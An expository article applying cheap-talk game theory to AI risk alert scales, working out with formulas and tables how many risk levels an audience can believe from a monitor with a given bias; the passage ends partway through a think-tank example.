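# Cheap talk and coarse AI risk announcements: when a monitor can only be believed in broad levels

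## What a risk monitor says and why its audience may doubt it

An AI alert scale is a short list of named levels that an organisation uses to tell others how dangerous an AI system, or AI progress in general, has become. OpenAI's scale has only two levels, "High" and "Critical". On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

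OpenAI's risk scale also had "low" and "medium" levels until the company dropped them in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a practical reason for the two that remain, which is that each carries a definite duty. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them during development as well. If the company chooses between only these two responses, it doesn't need a finer scale.

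Economics offers a less comfortable explanation for broad risk levels. If an organisation wants its listeners to react more or less strongly than they would choose to, they may believe its broad categories but nothing finer. A hundred-level scale would then be useless, even if the measurements behind it were good. Economists developed this theory for job offers, bargaining and politics. No published work appears to apply it to AI alert levels, so applying it here is an inference that depends on how well the model fits the AI case.

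### Who knows what, and who wants what

The monitor is the organisation that makes the announcement. It may be a developer testing its own models, a government institute or an independent research group. The audience is everyone who hears the announcement and decides how strongly to react, such as legislators, customers and the general public. The monitor knows the state, θ (the Greek letter theta), which is a number between 0 (nothing to worry about) and 1 (as serious as things get). The reaction is also a number between 0 and 1. For convenience the two scales match, so an audience that knew the state was 0.60 would choose a reaction of 0.60.

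All of this assumes that the monitor knows something its audience does not, which is easy to accept when the monitor is an AI developer. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence prepared with help from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests. Much of this information never leaves the company. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public, so outsiders cannot simply rerun the tests.

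The monitor's bias, b, is the gap between the reaction the monitor wants and the reaction the audience would want if it knew the state. A monitor with positive bias is alarmist, and one with negative bias is reassuring. If the state is 0.60, a monitor with a bias of 0.05 wants a reaction of 0.65, while one with a bias of −0.05 wants 0.55. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual reaction and the one it wanted, averaged over the possible states. In a given state θ, a reaction a gives the audience a loss of (a − θ)² and the monitor a loss of (a − θ − b)². Because the distance is squared, a miss twice as large causes four times the loss.

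We use one worked example throughout. Before the announcement, the audience thinks every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Losses are squared, and the bias is 0.05. We chose that value to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and nobody has measured it for any real monitor.

One might expect a reassuring bias from a developer that fears regulation. Bengio and colleagues note that commercial considerations often make it difficult for companies to share their risk assessments, that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. They do not accuse developers of understating risks, but a company that bears all the losses from a delay and only part of the harm from an accident has a reason to prefer a calm public.

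A developer may also gain from raising alarm, for example if strict rules would burden its smaller competitors more than itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. (Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit the companies it covers.) The accusation shows that one influential listener suspected Anthropic of a bias toward alarm, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic had one. A campaign group whose donations rise when people are frightened would face a similar suspicion, even if its staff believed everything they published.

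Public agencies can become alarmist without standing to gain anything. The public forgives a false alarm more easily than a missed disaster, and an official who understands this will lean towards the worst case. In *To Dodge Blame, Officials Prepare Public for Worst* (2011), a report by the American radio station WYSO, an interviewee observed that people don't get outraged at hype the way they do when officials tell them it is safe to stay and their house is then destroyed. Howard Kunreuther, a risk management specialist at the Wharton School, said in the same report that people say they want officials to focus on the likeliest dangers, yet expect protection from the ones they fear most, some of which are extremely unlikely.

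The audience cannot look up a monitor's bias, so it can only guess. The bias it suspects can be larger or smaller than the real one, or have the opposite sign.

### Cheap talk and its two opposites

Economists call a message cheap talk when it is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable", as Farrell (1987) put it in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*. Sending one message takes the monitor no more money or effort than sending another, the message obliges nobody to do anything, and no outsider can check it. But as Farrell and Rabin (1996) stress in *Cheap Talk*, people respond to such messages, and the response affects both sides. If the monitor misleads its audience badly enough, the audience will react in a way that the monitor dislikes too.

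Checkable evidence is one of two opposites of cheap talk. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the theory of cheap talk with the older theory of verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker may withhold information but cannot lie about it. A developer that gives its test results to an outside laboratory able to repeat the tests is close to that situation. It can still choose which results to share.

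Commitment, the other opposite of cheap talk, is the monitor's power to fix its reporting rule before it learns the state and to have others hold it to that rule. Publishing a framework in advance does not commit a company in this sense if it can rewrite the framework after seeing the test results. OpenAI, for example, describes its framework as a "living document", leaves final decisions on safeguards to its own leadership, and reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

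Few real announcements are pure cheap talk. At the Critical level, OpenAI must put safeguards in place earlier, which takes money and time, and in August the company also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. The pure case is a useful simplification because it isolates how much the monitor can achieve with words alone, before anyone adds costs, checks or binding rules.

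### How a suspicious audience listens

Theorists look for an equilibrium, meaning a habit of speaking and a habit of listening such that neither side would gain by changing its own habit alone. The monitor's habit determines which words it uses in each state. The audience knows the monitor's motives, works out in which states the monitor would choose the words it hears, and reacts to the average of those states. Less formally, listeners start with the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, as Farrell and Rabin put it, "Why would she want me to think that?"

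A firm called Rayco wants to hire Sally for either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If she enjoys whichever job suits her ability, she will tell the truth and Rayco will believe her, even though she can't prove it and could lie without penalty. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, her claim to have high ability gives Rayco no information, because she would make it either way.

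A campaign group that wanted the strongest possible reaction in every state would be in Sally's second position, and its audience would be right to ignore it. The monitor with a bias of 0.05 is somewhere in between. Both it and its audience want a stronger reaction when the situation is worse, but the reactions they want always differ by 0.05. They therefore share much common interest, though the audience's suspicion may still limit how much the monitor can credibly tell it.

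Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium, called babbling, in which the audience ignores everything the monitor says. The monitor has no reason to match its words to the state when nobody listens, and the audience has no reason to listen to words that do not depend on the state. In the worked case, the audience then reacts at 0.50 whatever it hears, with an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The monitor's average loss is slightly higher, at about 0.086, so neither side benefits from babbling. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when both sides share a language and want the same thing, because people do not normally assume that familiar words have lost their meaning. But when the incentive to lie is strong enough, babbling is the only equilibrium.

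The labels themselves don't matter. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as Rayco knew the code. Likewise, a monitor doesn't give its audience more information just by renaming "Critical" as "Level 5" or printing a scale with a hundred steps. The information in a label depends on which states lead the monitor to choose it.

People who hear weather forecasts sometimes have reason to discount them. According to a passage by the statistician Nate Silver, reproduced on the economics website Econlib, it historically rained only about 5% of the time when the Weather Channel announced a 20% chance of rain, and the exaggeration was deliberate. When the National Weather Service, the government's forecaster, announced a 20% chance, it rained 20% of the time. The University of Texas' *What's the chance of rain?* has tables for converting the Weather Channel's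 announced chances into observed frequencies. In the West, between April and September, it rained 10% of the time after an announced 20% and 29% of the time after an announced 30%, so the exaggeration there was mostly at the low end.

Nobody can draw up such a table for AI risk. Researchers at Texas had over 200,000 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, and they could check whether it had rained. Announcements that an AI system may have become critically dangerous are rare, and if the monitor's precautions work, the danger may never become visible. The audience therefore has to estimate how far to discount an announcement mostly from what it believes about the monitor's motives.

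### Why exact reports unravel

A conversion table also stops working once the speaker adjusts to it. For example, the monitor with a bias of 0.05 might observe a state of 0.60.

- If the audience believes exact reports, the monitor says "0.65" and gets the reaction of 0.65 that it wanted.
- If the audience has learned to subtract 0.05, the monitor says "0.70" and gets 0.65 again.

If the monitor had reported truthfully to a trusting audience, it would have lost 0.05², or 0.0025. By exaggerating, it loses nothing and the audience loses 0.0025 instead. The audience therefore has a reason to subtract more, which gives the monitor a reason to add more. Farrell and Rabin state the general rule that a speaker whose true value is t can claim t + b + c, where b is the speaker's bias and c is whatever amount the listener subtracts. If the discount grows by 0.05 a round, it reaches 0.40 after eight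 rounds, and the monitor then gives the same report, 1.00, the top of the scale, for every state of 0.55 or more. The same argument applies more slowly to a bias of 0.001, and it applies downwards to a reassuring monitor, which would begin by reporting 0.55.

Even an unbiased monitor has a motive to exaggerate if its audience suspects it of bias. Suppose the audience suspects a bias of 0.05. If the monitor truthfully reports 0.60, the audience's reaction will be 0.55. To get the reaction of 0.60 that both sides would want, the monitor has to report 0.65.

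People may be less calculating than this argument assumes. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. The Weather Channel's forecasters did not predict rain every day. But anyone can check a rain forecast by the following evening, which limits how much forecasters can exaggerate. A monitor of AI risk may not face that limit.

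Cheap talk can still be useful when exact reports fail. The unravelling argument assumes that a report must have a precise meaning to have any meaning, which Farrell and Rabin identify as its flaw. Suppose the audience can react in only two ways, at 0.20 or at 0.70. A monitor that sees a state of 0.10 would like a reaction of 0.15. A reaction of 0.20 is too high by 0.05, and one of 0.70 is too high by 0.55, so the monitor sends the calmer message, which is true. It would prefer to exaggerate slightly, but neither message lets it do so. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in every equilibrium of such a model, the monitor in effect reveals only which of several ranges the state lies in.

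A monitor may have a two-level scale because its designers could have used more levels but saw no need for them, which is roughly OpenAI's account, or because its audience is suspicious and would not believe anything finer. In the first case, the designers can add levels and the audience will learn more. In the second, extra levels will only invite exaggeration, so the effort should go into evidence, commitment or reducing the monitor's conflict of interest.

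To decide which account fits a particular scale, one can proceed as follows.

1. Work out how many levels an audience can believe for a given bias, and where the cutoffs between them fall.
2. Identify the bias that this audience suspects, whatever the monitor's real bias may be.
3. Compare the result with what the same monitor would announce if it could bind itself in advance.
4. Look for features that a forced scale would have and a freely chosen one would not.
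5. Check the theory against laboratory experiments, and against announcements about interest rates, terrorism, health and stocks.
6. Apply the results to what AI developers and evaluators announced in 2025 and 2026.
7. Where suspicion does limit the number of levels, ask what would make finer announcements believable.

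## Working out how many levels an audience can believe

A designer who knows a monitor's bias can calculate how many levels its audience can believe and where the cutoffs between them fall. In the worked case, this takes little more than adding up the levels' widths. The calculation relies on a theorem that Crawford and Sobel proved for a much wider class of situations.

### What Crawford and Sobel proved

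In Crawford and Sobel's model, the monitor can choose from an unlimited number of messages. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) restates the model's assumptions roughly as follows.

- In every state, each side has one favourite reaction and likes other reactions less the further they are from it.
- Both sides want a stronger reaction when the state is higher.
- The monitor's favourite reaction is above the audience's in every state. (For a reassuring monitor, turn the scale upside down.)
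- Both sides know everything about the situation except the state, which only the monitor knows. In particular, the audience knows the bias.

Losses need not be squared, and some states may be likelier than others.

A single number may not fully describe how serious AI progress is. In a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk, the professor acknowledges that the real state usually has many dimensions and suggests reading the number as the decision the listener would make if fully informed. This works as long as the possible reactions can be ordered from weaker to stronger.

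Under these assumptions the monitor can reveal only which of several ranges, or levels, the state lies in. Crawford and Sobel also proved that the number of levels has a maximum, and that there is at least one equilibrium for every number of levels from one up to that maximum.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides for a graduate course at MIT, gives a short argument for why the number of levels must have a ceiling. For any two reactions that the audience makes in an equilibrium, one weaker and one stronger, there is a state at which the monitor is indifferent between them. The monitor prefers the weaker reaction below that state and the stronger one above it. An audience that hears the message for the weaker reaction therefore knows that the state is no higher than the point of indifference, and reacts no more strongly than it would at that point. By the same reasoning, the stronger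 reaction is at least as strong as the audience would choose there. So the audience's favourite reaction at the point of indifference lies between the two reactions. The monitor's favourite does as well, or the monitor would not be indifferent. Since the two favourites are b apart, the two reactions are at least b apart.

With a bias of 0.05, a scale from 0 to 1 has room for at most 21 reactions that are at least 0.05 apart. This limit is crude, and the exact one is three. But the crude limit can be derived without calculations for a particular distribution, and the derivation shows why the problem arises. If two reactions are too close together, the monitor will use the stronger one when it should use the weaker.

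In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found some incorrect statements in the original paper's proof. They gave a counterexample to the faulty reasoning and a correct proof of the theorem, which still holds. According to Wolitzky, the error was in the step meant to show that if an equilibrium exists with some number of levels, another exists with one fewer. The worked case does not depend on that step, because one can write down its equilibria directly.

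### Finding the cutoffs

The simplest informative scale has two levels, "low" and "high". The gap between the audience's reactions to them, such as 0.20 and 0.70 in the earlier example, keeps the monitor from exaggerating in mild states.

Suppose the cutoff is at t. All states are equally likely, so an audience that hears "low" reacts at the middle of the low range, t/2, and one that hears "high" reacts at the middle of the high range, (1 + t)/2. At the cutoff itself, the monitor must be indifferent between the two. If it preferred the stronger reaction there, it would also prefer it in states slightly below, and would call some of them "high". The monitor's favourite reaction at the cutoff is t + b, so t + b must be exactly halfway between the two reactions. Solving for t gives

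t = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.05, the cutoff is at 0.40 and the reactions are 0.20 and 0.70. With a bias of 0.25, the cutoff falls to 0 and the low level vanishes. A monitor with a bias of 0.25 or more cannot make its audience believe anything.

The same reasoning works for longer scales.

1. Take two neighbouring levels, the lower with width w and the upper with width v. The audience reacts at the middle of each, so the lower reaction is w/2 below the cutoff and the upper one is v/2 above it.
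2. At the cutoff, the monitor wants a reaction b higher than the cutoff. The lower reaction misses this by w/2 + b, and the upper one misses it by v/2 − b.
3. The monitor is indifferent only if the two misses are equal, so v = w + 4b.

Each level must therefore be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. If the lowest level has width w and there are N levels, their widths are w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on. Together they must fill the scale from 0 to 1:

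Nw + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The lowest level needs a positive width, which leaves less than the whole scale for the other term. The ceiling is thus the largest N for which

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

Solving for w gives the width of the lowest level, 1/N − 2b(N − 1). The cutoff above level i, counting from the bottom, is i/N − 2bi(N − i).

The audience's loss follows from the widths. When the state is equally likely to be anywhere in a level of width w and the audience reacts at its middle, the average squared miss is w²/12. Averaging over all N levels gives a loss of

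1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the audience's loss if the scale had N equal levels. The second is the extra loss that arises because the monitor's bias requires the levels to be unequal.

| Bias | Most levels the audience can believe | Width of lowest level | Width of highest level | Audience's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0833 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.0308 |
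| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.0159 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 0.0033 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.0003 |

Rearranging the formula gives the limit on bias for a given scale. An audience can believe N levels only if the bias is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). The limit is 0.025 for five levels, about 0.0056 for ten, and about 0.00005 for a hundred, which is one part in 20,000 of the whole range of reactions. On a long scale, doubling the number of levels cuts the limit to about a quarter.

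The number of levels can mislead readers about how much the audience learns. If the bias falls from 0.05 to 0.04, a fourth level becomes possible, but it covers only the states from 0 to 0.01. The audience's loss with four levels is 0.0132, compared with 0.0135 if the same monitor used only three. Each new level starts as a narrow range at the bottom of the scale and widens as the bias shrinks further.

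### The worked case in full

With a bias of 0.05, 2bN(N − 1) is 0.6 for three levels and 1.2 for four. Four levels would not fit even if the lowest had no width, because the other three would have to be at least 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 wide.

The lowest of the three levels is 1/3 − 0.2, or 0.133, wide. Each level is 0.2 wider than the one below it, so the middle level is 0.333 wide and the highest is 0.533 wide. The cutoffs are therefore at 0.133 and 0.467, and the audience reacts at 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733.

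One can check both cutoffs by hand. At a state of 0.133, the monitor wants a reaction of 0.183, which is midway between the lowest and middle reactions, 0.117 from each. At 0.467, it wants 0.517, which is midway between the middle and highest reactions, 0.217 from each.

Away from the cutoffs, the monitor strictly prefers the honest level. For example, at a state of 0.45 it wants a reaction of 0.50. The honest report, "middle", leads to a reaction of 0.300, which is too weak by 0.200. The only stronger reaction available is 0.733, which is too strong by 0.233, so the monitor reports honestly even though it would prefer a slightly stronger reaction. At a state of 0.60 it wants 0.65, and the honest report, "high", leads to 0.733, which is stronger than it wants even with its bias toward alarm.

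The three levels reduce the audience's loss by about four fifths, from 0.0833 to 0.0159. The monitor's own loss is higher than the audience's by b², or 0.0025. Nearly 80% of the audience's remaining loss comes from the highest level. The audience's root-mean-square error is about 0.04 when it hears "low" and about 0.15 when it hears "high", so the scale is least precise in the states where a mistake about AI risk would probably matter most.

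### Which end of the scale gets the detail

An alarmist monitor can credibly draw fine distinctions among calm states but only coarse ones among serious states. The audience has little reason to doubt an alarmist who plays a danger down, since doing so goes against the alarmist's interest. But the alarmist would like to report great danger in many states, so the audience can believe such a report only if it covers many states.

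For a reassuring monitor the whole pattern flips. With a bias of −0.05, the cutoffs are at 0.533 and 0.867.

| Level | States, bias 0.05 | Reaction | States, bias −0.05 | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

The audience should therefore react differently to the same word depending on which monitor uses it. "High" means the state is at least 0.867 when it comes from the reassuring monitor, but only at least 0.467 when it comes from the alarmist. "Low" from the reassuring monitor gives little comfort, because it covers more than half of all states. An audience that mistook one monitor for the other would react to "high" at 0.733 when it should react at 0.933, or the reverse. The audience's average loss is the same for both monitors,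 but someone who cares mainly about telling a grave situation from a catastrophic one learns more from the reassuring monitor.

This pattern depends on the monitor learning the exact state for free. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015), the speaker decides how much costly information to gather before speaking, as a doctor does when choosing which tests to run. A speaker biased upwards can then be more precise about high states than about low ones. Testing an AI system for dangerous abilities takes money and time, so the direction in which the levels of an alert scale widen is weaker evidence of the monitor's bias than the worked case suggests.

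The pattern also depends on the state being able to take any value. Wolitzky considers a state that can only be 0, 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. If the bias is 3/16, or about 0.19, exact reports fail as before, because at a state of 0 the monitor wants a reaction of 0.19, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0, so it exaggerates by one step. If the bias is less than half a step, or 0.125, the monitor tells the truth, because it cannot exaggerate by less than a full step. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 could report all four states truthfully, whereas on a continuous scale it could use only two levels.

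An audience can believe more levels of an alert scale than the table allows if dangers come in a few distinct kinds with large gaps between the reactions they deserve. Wolitzky adds that truthful reporting eventually breaks down as the steps get smaller. Cutting a continuous danger into named steps does not create real gaps. The monitor would still know where within a step the situation lay, and would be tempted to report the next step up when it was near the top.

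### Why an audience may believe fewer levels than it could

Scales with fewer levels than the ceiling are also equilibria. With a bias of 0.05, an equilibrium scale can have three levels, two or one, and the one-level scale is babbling.

| Levels | Cutoffs | Reactions | Audience's loss | Monitor's loss when the state is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.500 | 0.0833 | 0.2025 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.200, 0.700 | 0.0233 | 0.0225 |
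| 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.300, 0.733 | 0.0159 | 0.0003 |

A monitor cannot get its audience to believe three levels instead of two just by introducing a third word. If the audience treats the new word as a synonym for an old one, the monitor has no reason to use it differently, and nothing proves the audience wrong.

The designer also cannot add a level by splitting one of the two levels and leaving the other alone. The two-level scale has its cutoff at 0.400, and the three-level scale has no cutoff there. The equilibrium with the most levels is usually called "most informative", but Chen and colleagues note that this name is misleading because the equilibrium's levels generally do not subdivide those of the others. For example, a state of 0.43 counts as "high" on the two-level scale and gets a reaction of 0.700, but counts as "middle" on the three-level scale and gets a reaction of 0.300.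 An organisation that adds a level to its alert scale therefore has to redefine the old levels, and its audience has to know that they have changed.

The number of levels an audience believes gives only an upper limit on the bias. If an audience rationally believes two levels, and the other assumptions of the worked case hold, the bias must be below 0.25. It could still be 0.05 or even zero, because both sides can be stuck using a coarser scale than they need.

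Crawford and Sobel expect the equilibrium with the most levels because both sides prefer it before the monitor learns the state. Their proof of this shared preference needs a further technical condition, which the worked case satisfies. With squared losses, the monitor's loss is always the audience's loss plus b², so whatever reduces one reduces the other. If a monitor and its audience could choose among these three scales in advance, both would choose the one with three levels.

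Chen and colleagues find this argument weak, because the monitor speaks after it has learned the state, and by then it may prefer a less informative equilibrium. At a state of 0.45, for example, it wants a reaction of 0.50, which is exactly what babbling produces, while the three-level scale produces 0.300. The standard methods for ruling out implausible equilibria don't help either. They depend on who would gain from sending an unexpected message, but in cheap talk every equilibrium has a version in which no message is unexpected. Farrell proposed a stricter test in 1993, but when a case like this one has more than one equilibrium, none of them passes it.

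Chen and colleagues propose a test called "no incentive to separate", which looks only at the lowest state. An equilibrium passes if a monitor that knows the state is 0 would not gain by proving it, if it could. In the worked case, proof would bring a reaction of 0. The monitor wants a reaction of 0.05, so its loss would be 0.0025. Its loss is 0.2025 under babbling and 0.0225 on the two-level scale, so both fail the test because the monitor would do better by proving the state. On the three-level scale its loss is only 0.0003, so only that scale passes.

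In the worked case, the test picks out the longest scale because the calmest monitor would gain from proof exactly when there is room for another level below the lowest one. Both are true exactly when the lowest level is wider than 4b, which is 0.2 here. The lowest level is 0.4 wide on the two-level scale, which leaves room for another, but only 0.133 wide on the three-level scale, which does not. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever an equilibrium fails their test, another exists with one more level, and that under Crawford and Sobel's technical condition only the longest scale passes.

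The intuition behind the test is that an audience should believe an alarmist who says there is nothing to worry about, since no alarmist would want to say so falsely. Chen and colleagues also support the test with two small changes to the model. One adds a slight chance that the monitor is simply honest and a slight chance that the audience is simply trusting. The other gives the monitor a small penalty for lying. They consider only equilibria in which more serious states lead to higher messages and higher messages lead to stronger reactions. The outcomes that remain as these changes shrink towards zero all pass the test.

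Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, reached a similar result for a speaker who sends both a formal report, which takes some effort to falsify, and a casual remark, which takes none. When falsifying the report takes little enough effort, a speaker biased upwards files the highest possible report in every state, and the casual remarks carry all the information. Babbling is ruled out because a speaker in the calmest state can set itself apart by filing one of the lower reports that nobody else uses. With equally likely states and squared losses, only the scale with the most levels remains. If this carries over to AI alerts, a monitor whose formal rating is always at the top of the scale may still be informative, but the audience should listen to the commentary around the rating.

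Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, replace lying costs with the assumption that both sides agree on the order of the labels, so a higher label never means a calmer state. The monitor and the audience then take turns choosing the best response to the other's last strategy. Under Crawford and Sobel's condition, this process leads to the equilibrium with the most levels from any starting point. Repeatedly discarding every strategy that another strategy matches or beats leads to the same equilibrium.

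Their result also implies that an alarmist uses only the highest labels. On a scale from 1 to 10, a monitor with a bias of 0.05 would use 8, 9 and 10, with 8 meaning that the state is below 0.133. If a label at the top were unused, the audience would take it to mean a state of 1, and a monitor in a serious state would switch to it. The audience would take an unused label at the bottom to mean a state of 0, and no alarmist wants the reaction to that. So an audience may understand an alert scale perfectly well even if its lower levels are never used, because it knows that 8 is the usual label for "calm".

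These arguments make it reasonable to expect the longest scale when the monitor and its audience have dealt with each other often enough to learn each other's habits. They are less convincing for a new scale that the monitor has used only once or twice, because an audience that has never heard "middle" used in practice has had no chance to learn what it covers.

### When some states are likelier than others

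The worked case assumes that a catastrophe is at least as likely as a false alarm. Few people would accept that assumption about AI, but the exact calculation becomes difficult without it. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) offers an approximation that works for almost any distribution of states, as long as the bias is small.

When all states are equally likely and the bias b is constant, the level containing state θ has a width of about √(8bθ), so the width grows with the square root of the state. For example, with a bias of 0.02, the exact cutoffs are 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64, the squares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

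Although Dilmé derived the formula for very small biases, it is already fairly accurate at a bias of 0.05. For a state of 0.80, it gives a width of 0.57, and the true width is 0.53. For a state of 0.30, it gives 0.35, and the true width is 0.33. The formula is inaccurate near the bottom of the scale. For a state of 0.10, it gives 0.20, and the true width is 0.13.

When states are not equally likely, the audience no longer reacts at the middle of a level but leans towards the likelier end. If serious states are rarer than mild ones, the audience that hears "high" reacts below the middle of the high range. To an alarmist monitor this looks like extra resistance, and Dilmé treats it as a bias of the audience's own. What determines how quickly the levels widen is the monitor's bias minus the audience's. If f(θ) measures how likely each state is, and the monitor has a constant positive bias, the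 squared width of the level containing θ is approximately

8b × [the integral of f(s)^(2/3) from s = 0 to s = θ] ÷ f(θ)^(2/3).

Dilmé's examples include a likelihood that falls in a straight line to zero at the top of the scale and one that rises in a straight line from zero at the bottom. For a bias of 0.01, the formula gives the following approximate widths for the level around a state of 0.50:

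- 0.23 if serious states are rarer than mild ones
- 0.20 if all states are equally likely
- 0.15 if serious states are more common than mild ones.

An audience that thinks catastrophe unlikely will therefore get even coarser warnings from an alarmist monitor than the worked case implies. For a reassuring monitor, the comparison reverses. If serious states are rare, the audience's caution about them works in the same direction as the monitor's bias, so the two sides disagree less. A bias of −0.01 then gives a width of about 0.15 around the same state.

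The approximation also implies that the audience's loss is about b/3 when all states are equally likely. For a bias of 0.01 this gives 0.0033, which matches the exact figure in the table. For 0.05 it gives 0.0167, while the exact figure is 0.0159. Halving a small bias therefore halves the audience's loss, although it allows only about 40% more levels. The loss is also about b/3 when the likelihood falls in a straight line, because the audience seldom hears the very wide levels at the top. But that audience was less uncertain to begin with. With no information, its loss would be 1/18, or 0.056, instead of 0.083, so it has learned less from the monitor when left with the same loss.

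## Identifying the bias the audience suspects

The formula for the number of levels assumes that the monitor wants the same extra reaction in every state and that the audience knows how much extra. Real audiences seldom know this. They may think that the monitor overreacts only to large dangers, or they may suspect a motive without being sure of it. The believable scale is different in each of these cases, so a designer has to find out what the audience suspects before counting levels.

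### A bias that grows with the danger

A monitor and its audience may agree about harmless situations but disagree about dangerous ones. Suppose a government institute counts harm to people abroad, which its legislators do not count, and therefore wants a reaction 1.125 times as strong as the one they would choose. Its bias is zero when there is no danger, about 0.06 in a state of 0.50, and 0.125 in the most serious state.

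The legislators can believe infinitely many levels from this institute. The cutoffs are at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each level is half as wide as the one above it. At the cutoff of 1/2, for example, the institute wants a reaction of 0.5625. The level from 0.50 to 1 brings a reaction of 0.75, and the level from 0.25 to 0.50 brings 0.375. The institute's preferred reaction is midway between the two, so it is indifferent between the levels, as it must be at a cutoff. The same holds at each lower cutoff, with all these numbers halved each time.

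With a constant bias, each level must be wider than the one below it by 4b, and these additions soon use up the scale. The same rule holds here, except that b is now the bias at the cutoff. The addition is 0.25 at the cutoff of 1/2 but only 0.125 at the cutoff of 1/4, so there is always room for another level at the bottom. In general, if a monitor wants k times the audience's reaction, each cutoff is r times the next one up, where

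(1 + r)² = 4kr.

A multiplier of 1.05 gives r = 0.64, with cutoffs at about 0.64, 0.41, 0.26 and so on.

The institute's infinite scale is only slightly more informative than a scale with four levels. Its top level covers half of all states, and the legislators' loss is 1/84, or 0.0119, compared with 0.0125 for four levels. The legislators are still better off than they would be with a monitor whose bias is constant at 0.0625, the institute's average. That monitor could use at most three levels, and its audience's loss would be 0.0197.

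In 1991, Melumad and Shibano analysed biases that change linearly with the state. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, restates a more general result. An equilibrium exists for every number of levels if the bias is "outward", meaning that the monitor wants a reaction at least as strong as the audience wants at the top of the scale and at least as weak at the bottom. The institute's bias qualifies because the two sides agree at zero. Gordon also examines which equilibria the two sides would return to after a small disturbance if each kept responding to the other's last move. With a bias like the institute's, they would not return to any equilibrium with a finite number of levels, so the theory gives no reason to expect a particular number.

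The result depends on the institute and the legislators agreeing when the danger is zero. If the institute also wanted 0.01 more reaction in every state, perhaps because its budget depends on public attention, the number of levels would be limited again, to five. The legislators' loss would rise only to 0.0147, though, which is far less than the drop from infinitely many levels to five suggests. One can tell the two kinds of bias apart by asking what the monitor would want if the danger turned out to be zero. A campaign group that would then have to close has a different bias from an institute that would happily move on to other work.

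A monitor and its audience can also agree somewhere in the middle. For example, a cautious agency that dislikes both panic and complacency might want every reaction pulled an eighth of the way back towards 0.50. Gordon calls such a bias "inward". This agency can use up to five levels, with cutoffs at 0.045, 0.318, 0.682 and 0.955, but its audience is better off with four. The four-level scale has cutoffs at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 and a loss of 0.0069, compared with 0.0074 for five levels. The four-level scale is also the one that passes Gordon's test, because in symmetric cases the only stable equilibrium has one level fewer than the maximum. The usual advice to expect the longest scale therefore fails for this kind of agency.

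### A monitor that always wants more alarm

A campaign group that wants the strongest possible reaction in every state is like Sally when she wanted the better-paid job whatever her ability. Kevin Smith's Stanford lecture slides on disclosure include a short proof that such a speaker cannot influence its audience. If two of the group's messages led to different reactions, it would send the one with the stronger reaction in every state, even when it was supposed to send the other. So every message it uses must lead to the same reaction, as in babbling.

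Smith notes one exception, though it doesn't change the audience's reaction. The group could say "tea" when the state is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and "coffee" otherwise. Both words leave the average at 0.50, so the group has no reason to misuse either. The audience learns whether the situation is extreme, but not in which direction. That could still help with some other decision, such as how much to spend on an investigation, provided the group did not care about the outcome of that decision.

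Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, work out how much a speaker can achieve when it cares only about what the audience does and not about the state. Such a speaker must be indifferent between all the messages it uses. Their leading example is a think tank advising a lawmaker, who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other bad, with even odds, and only the think tank knows which. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if it is at least 75% likely to be the good one. The think tank values reform 2 at two points, reform 1 at one point and inaction at zero, whichever reform is good.

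If the lawmaker simply believed its advice, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. But the following arrangement is an equilibrium.

1. When reform 2 is good, the think tank recommends it. When reform 1 is good, it recommends reform 1 two thirds of the time and reform 2 one third of the time.
2. A recommendation of reform 1 is therefore always right, and the lawmaker follows it. The think tank gets one point.
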